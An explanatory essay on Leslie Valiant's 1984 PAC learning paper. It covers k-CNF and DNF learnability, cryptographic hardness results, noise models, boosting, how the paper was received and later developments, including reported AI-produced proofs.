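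Valiant did not claim that these oracles were reasonable, and said that the line between reasonable and unreasonable ones did not seem sharp. He offered them only as a way of understanding learnability. His doubts were justified, because an expert who recognises tables without knowing how can say whether a given object is a table, but can hardly answer questions about every prime implicant of the rule.

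The stronger oracles turned out to be unnecessary for formulas without negations. *Learning Read-Once Formulas with Queries*, by Angluin, Hellerstein and Karpinski, shows how to learn these formulas exactly by asking only whether the target accepts particular complete descriptions. Chistikov's *Using Relevance Queries for Identification of Read-Once Functions* puts the number of these questions at the order of t². Such questions alone are not enough if the formula may contain negations, but Angluin and colleagues handle that case with a polynomial-time algorithm that can also propose a complete formula and receive a counterexample if it is wrong.

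### The k-CNF algorithm on random solutions

Valiant's k-CNF theorem holds for every distribution. Servedio notes that any learner with such a guarantee needs a number of examples that grows as t, the number of variables, raised to a power roughly proportional to k, unless k is close to t. Two recent papers show that the same algorithm can learn from far fewer examples when they are drawn uniformly from the formula's solutions (complete descriptions that satisfy it).

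The saving can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 variables, and the target's clauses each have three literals and share no variables. A solution can set a clause's three variables in seven ways. The wrong clauses that are hardest to eliminate take two literals from one target clause and one from another. A random solution makes the first two literals false with probability 1/7 and the third false with probability 3/7, so it violates the wrong clause with probability 3/49. There are about 1.3 billion possible three-literal clauses, but after 410 examples the chance that any wrong clause remains is below 1 percent. The finite-class bound is about 92 billion examples for ε = δ = 0.01, and it guarantees only an approximate answer.

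Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning CNF formulas from uniform random solutions in the local lemma regime*, proved that this happens much more generally. Let r be the largest number of clauses in which any variable occurs. If k is somewhat larger than log₂ r and any two clauses share few variables compared with k, Valiant's algorithm finds an exactly equivalent formula from a number of examples proportional to log t. No algorithm can do better, even when the clauses share no variables. They also proved a bound for formulas with randomly chosen clauses, where the number of examples grows more slowly than any fixed root of t once k is large enough. That theorem requires k to be at least 100,000, so it is of purely theoretical interest.

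Without the limit on shared variables, random solutions may almost never violate some wrong clause, and any algorithm may need exponentially many examples to find the exact formula. Feng, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Learning CNF Formulas from Uniform Random Solutions*, dropped the limit and instead allowed the learned formula to miss a fraction ε of the solutions. For k of at least 100, and ignoring logarithmic factors, Valiant's algorithm then needs about t/ε examples if k is at least roughly 2 log₂ r, t²/ε if k is at least roughly 1.5 log₂ r, and t³/ε if k is at least roughly 1.33 log₂ r. The power of t depends on how k compares with log₂ r, and no longer on k itself.

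They also constructed formulas on which the algorithm needs this many examples. In the t² case, the formula consists of many independent blocks of variables, each of which is rarely "on". The sample contains no solution in which, say, blocks 3 and 17 are both on, so the learner keeps a clause that forbids this combination, the same mistake made by the learner that never saw a student over 65. Each such clause excludes very few solutions, but there are so many pairs of blocks that together the clauses exclude a substantial share. The paper also describes a method that needs only about t/ε examples for any fixed k and r, but its running time is exponential.

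## How was the paper received, and what became of its open questions?

Most of Valiant's fellow theorists thought a rigorous theory of learning was absurd. He told Kearns that they regarded learning as ill-defined and beyond scientific explanation. He remembered that a colleague, probably at the conference where he presented the paper, moved to stand beside him to show support and then asked, "Are you serious?"

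Valiant thought it important that a small group of theorists had taken up the model. He recalled that the response in artificial intelligence depended on how theoretically minded each person was. He had deliberately kept the paper simple so that a broad audience would understand the definition. Its proofs were much simpler than those in his earlier papers, so people outside theoretical computer science could follow them.

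### Objections from machine learning researchers

In *A Critique of the Valiant Model* (1989), Wray Buntine objected that the model analysed the worst case instead of the average one, ignored how informative a particular sample was, and gave the learner no way to prefer some rules to others. He thought these flaws made its confidence estimates too conservative. David Haussler's 1990 survey of PAC learning discussed another common complaint, that real data are noisy and need not follow any target rule.

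Buntine was right that the bounds can be very loose for a particular source of examples, such as random solutions of a k-CNF formula. But they hold for every distribution, and a learner can rely on a smaller sample only if it knows where its examples come from. Theorists later also studied particular distributions. Servedio notes that this arguably goes against the spirit of the original model, in which the distribution represents an unknown and arbitrarily complex environment.

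In 1985, Valiant himself studied learning from noisy data, in which an adversary replaces a fraction of the examples with arbitrary ones. He showed how to learn k-CNF when this fraction is small, and suspected that learning might be feasible only when errors are very rare. Kearns and Ming Li later proved that for nearly every concept class, no learner can guarantee an error below 5 percent if the adversary replaces more than about 9 percent of the examples.

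Random mistakes do much less harm. Angluin and Laird proved in 1988 that a machine can learn ANDs even if each label has a 49 percent chance of being wrong, although it then needs far more examples. Kearns extended this to any learner that uses only estimated frequencies, such as how often a wooden object is a table. Most known PAC algorithms can work this way, but the one for parity rules cannot. These rules are true when an odd number of certain attributes are true. With correct labels, the learner can find the rule by solving linear equations, but a few wrong labels make this method fail, and nobody knows a polynomial-time alternative.

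The assumption that the target belongs to a known class has been harder to drop. In the agnostic model of Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie, the labels may follow no rule at all, and the learner has to do almost as well as the best rule in a chosen class. They showed that an efficient agnostic learner for ANDs would give an efficient PAC learner for DNF, which nobody has found. Every AND is also a linear threshold rule, but a later result shows that even when some AND fits 99 percent of the data, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a linear threshold rule that fits 51 percent, unless P = NP.

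### Enough examples, too much computation

A commentary on the prize, reprinted in MacTutor's *Leslie Valiant receives the 2010 A M Turing Award*, argues that clear foundations matter most when something fails. Without them, a researcher whose program fails to learn a task can't tell whether the program is bad or the task is impossible. Valiant's limit on computation makes most proofs of impossibility interesting, because the number of examples needed is seldom the obstacle.

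There are at most 10 to the power 7,246 circuits with 50 inputs and 1,000 gates, where each gate combines two inputs or earlier results in one of 16 ways. The finite-class bound depends on the number of circuits only through its logarithm, so about 1.7 million examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.01. The learner must then find a circuit that fits all the examples, but there are too many circuits to try each one, and there may be no faster method.

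Valiant's evidence for this came from cryptography. A cipher with a fixed key is a function that is easy to compute for anyone who has the key. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks messages and sees how the cipher encodes them. If the cipher is good, then even after polynomially many choices the attacker cannot feasibly find a program that approximates it on new messages. A learner with an oracle is in the same position as the attacker, so if good ciphers exist, some easily computed functions are not learnable.

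Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had just given this argument a firm basis by showing, in 1984, how to construct families of pseudorandom functions. Each key gives one function, which is easy to compute with the key. Without the key, no polynomial-time test can distinguish the function from a completely random one by querying its values. A learner would provide such a test, because one could have it learn the unknown function and then check its rule on a few fresh inputs. The rule would nearly always be right if the function came from the family, but only about half the time if the function were completely random.

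So no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions, even if it can query them and all inputs are equally likely. With 128-bit keys, about 9,300 examples contain enough information for 99 percent accuracy, so the difficulty is entirely computational. Such families of functions exist if any functions are one-way, meaning easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Kearns and Valiant wanted to know whether simpler classes are also unlearnable. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, they used public-key ciphers, which let anyone encode a message but only the holder of a secret key decode it. Servedio explains the method with a version of the RSA cipher. The public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes, and the code for a message x is the remainder when x³ is divided by N. If N is 55 and x is 7, then x³ is 343 and the code is 13. An attacker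 can therefore produce examples of decoding without the secret key, by encoding 7 and recording that 13 decodes to 7. A learner that could generalise from such examples would break the cipher.

Decoding means raising the code to a secret power, in this case 27, and seems to require a circuit with many layers. Kearns and Valiant moved most of that work into the input. Along with the code, 13, they supplied the remainders of its 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th powers, which are 4, 16, 36 and 31. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, the decoder only has to multiply 31, 36, 4 and 13 and take the remainder, which is 7. With the extra numbers, a Boolean formula of polynomial size can do the decoding. They don't help an attacker, who could have computed them anyway.

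So if the cipher is secure, no polynomial-time algorithm can PAC learn polynomial-size Boolean formulas, whatever form its answer takes. Kearns and Valiant proved similar results for finite automata and for shallow circuits of majority gates, a simple kind of neural network.

### When the form of the answer matters

Leonard Pitt and Valiant found that how hard a class is to learn can depend on the form in which the learner must state its answer. Multiplying out turns "p1p2 OR p3p4" into "(p1 OR p3)(p1 OR p4)(p2 OR p3)(p2 OR p4)". In the same way, any DNF formula with three terms becomes a 3-CNF formula, which Valiant's 1984 algorithm can learn. But unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn three-term DNF formulas if its answer must also be a three-term DNF formula.

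The proof uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It gives each point a variable and a positive example in which only that variable is 0. It gives each line a negative example in which only the variables of its two endpoints are 0.

A valid colouring gives a DNF formula that fits these examples. The term for red is the AND of the variables of all points that are not red. It accepts the example for each red point and rejects the example for each line, because at least one end of the line is not red. The terms for the other colours work the same way. Conversely, if a three-term formula fits the examples, colouring each point by a term that accepts its example gives a valid colouring. This works because a term that accepted the examples for both ends of a line could not mention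 either end's variable, so it would also accept the line's negative example.

The 3-CNF answer is enough for someone who only needs predictions, but a learner may predict well without being able to produce the short, readable formula. Under the same assumption, later researchers ruled out learning even two-term DNF formulas when the learner must output a DNF formula with a fixed number of terms, however large.

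### Would P = NP make everything learnable?

Valiant raised this question about all interesting classes. In the standard PAC model the answer is yes, as long as the rules are quick to evaluate. Checking whether a rule fits a sample is then quick, so if P = NP, finding a rule that fits would also be quick, and the finite-class bound guarantees that this rule is probably accurate. Nobody can therefore prove that learning such a class takes too much computation without proving or assuming that P ≠ NP.

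Even if P = NP, not every class would be learnable in the 1984 model, because some classes with a single hidden exception require too many questions, however fast the learner computes. P versus NP was still unsolved on 4 November 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote *Another Step Towards Optiland* for the blog Computational Complexity.

### The DNF problem

Valiant asked in 1984 and again in 1985 for a polynomial-time algorithm that learns DNF formulas. Nobody has found one that learns from random examples alone, and most of the evidence suggests that none exists.

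Banning negations doesn't make this problem easier. Kearns, Li, Pitt and Valiant showed in 1987 that a learner can replace each negation with a new variable, so that "p1 AND NOT p2" becomes "p1 AND q2", where q2 is always the opposite of p2. The new formula is monotone, and a learner that works for every distribution still works when p2 and q2 always differ. This substitution fails if the learner needs an oracle, because it may query the oracle on a description in which p2 and q2 are both 1, which corresponds to nothing in the original problem.

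Aizenstein and Pitt showed that Valiant's greedy approach of collecting prime implicants can take exponential time. In November 2025, Servedio still listed the method he and Adam Klivans published in 2004 as the fastest known. For formulas with polynomially many terms, it takes about 2 to the power n^(1/3) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The method uses the fact that for any DNF formula there is a polynomial of fairly low degree that is negative exactly when the formula is false. The learner treats each product of variables in the polynomial as a new variable and finds the coefficients by linear programming. Servedio's survey also indicates why this approach has stalled. In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert found a DNF formula that needs a polynomial of degree about n^(1/3).

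The strongest evidence that DNF is hard to learn comes from random formulas. A k-CNF formula with enough random clauses almost certainly has no solution, but researchers know no fast way to confirm this. Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proved that a fast DNF learner would provide a fast way, even if the learner could state its answer in any form (recounted in *The Quantum Learning Menagerie*, 2026).

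*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) describes a related argument by Daniely and Gal Vardi, in which a DNF formula hides a secret. Suppose the secret is a string of 1,000 bits, and a public rule P turns any five bits into one. Each example names five positions in the string, using five blocks of 1,000 variables that each mark one position. Its label is the result of applying P to the bits at those positions. A DNF formula with at most 32 terms can compute the label, using one term for each five-bit pattern that P turns into 1. Each term checks that no marked position holds the wrong bit for its pattern.

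If P is well chosen, there may be no polynomial-time algorithm that can distinguish the labels from random ones, and then none can predict them. For this to hold with larger samples, P has to use more bits, so the formula needs more terms. On this assumption, any algorithm needs a higher power of n as the number of terms grows, as the k-CNF method does.

Such assumptions can turn out to be false. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz first used a stronger one, which other researchers soon refuted. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponential time hypothesis is false, as Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Under this hypothesis, deciding whether a 3-CNF formula with n variables has a solution takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. The proof removes the basis for a lower bound, cited by Servedio, on learners that must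 answer with a DNF formula, because that bound assumed a randomised version of the hypothesis. The new algorithm is still much slower than polynomial, so it does not refute the assumptions about random formulas or hidden secrets.

DNF is much easier to learn if all descriptions are equally likely. A term with 20 literals then accepts fewer than one description in a million, so the learner can ignore long terms. In 1997, Jeffrey Jackson used other methods to find a polynomial-time algorithm for this case, provided the learner can also ask questions.

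Asking questions also helps a learner when the distribution is arbitrary. These questions include proposing a complete formula and receiving a counterexample. Since 1992, the best algorithms for learning DNF formulas with k terms had needed a number of steps proportional to 2ᵏ. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to about 2 to the power √k, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. A learner can therefore handle roughly (log n)² terms in polynomial time, up from about log n. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) also showed how to list candidates for a single term of an unknown DNF formula in slightly more than polynomial time.

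However, questions may not be enough to solve the general problem. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov proved, under a plausible cryptographic assumption, that polynomial-size DNF is either learnable without questions or not learnable even with them. Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 73 papers on theoretical computer science that an OpenAI model had produced by 7 October 2026. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about approximation, but none is about learning DNF.

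### From weak learners to accurate ones

Kearns and Valiant also asked whether a learner that is only slightly better than guessing can always be turned into an accurate one. Schapire proved in 1990 that it can. His method trains one rule on ordinary examples, a second on examples chosen so that the first gets exactly half of them right, and a third on examples where the first two disagree. The three rules then take a majority vote. If the learner's rules are wrong 40 percent of the time, whatever the distribution, the vote is wrong at most 3(0.4)² − 2(0.4)³ of the time, or 35.2 percent. Treating the vote as a new learner and repeating the process brings the error below 3 percent after five rounds, counting the first.

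This technique, called boosting, depends on Valiant's requirement that a learner succeed for every distribution, because the second and third rules train on artificial distributions. Boosting can fail if the learner works only when all descriptions are equally likely. Under that condition, a polynomial-time algorithm can do slightly better than guessing on any monotone function, but none can do much better. Yoav Freund and Schapire later developed AdaBoost, a practical version of boosting that became widely used in machine learning.

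### Prizes and deep learning

In 1986 Valiant won the Nevanlinna Prize, which is given for mathematical work in computer science. On 9 March 2011 the Association for Computing Machinery announced that he had won the 2010 Turing Award. The commentary that MacTutor reprints suggests the 1984 paper may be his greatest single contribution, but also covers his work on counting, algebraic computation and parallel computing.

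Valiant had shown that counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. An algorithm can quickly tell whether the points of a network can be divided into linked pairs, but counting the ways to divide them is as hard as any counting problem of this type. He also created an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. Kowal (2026), in *Claude zmierzył się z matematycznym problemem sprzed 47 lat*, reports that a Claude model settled that counterpart in a proof that Anthropic published in November 2026. In parallel computing, Valiant found that sending each packet of data to a random intermediate point first makes congestion very unlikely.

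In 2017 Kearns asked Valiant about deep learning, which seemed to succeed with complicated functions that theory suggests are hard to learn. Valiant answered that the PAC model defines what a learner should achieve but not how. In his view, the new algorithms are good at exactly supervised learning in the PAC sense, using far more data and computation than before. He compared them to the heuristics people use for hard optimisation problems, which often work although nobody understands why. The hardness results are compatible with deep learning's success, because they rule out fast learners for whole classes, and the functions that occur in practice may be easier. Valiant thought that why these algorithms work was a good subject for theory. He considered combining learning with reasoning a big open problem for artificial intelligence.
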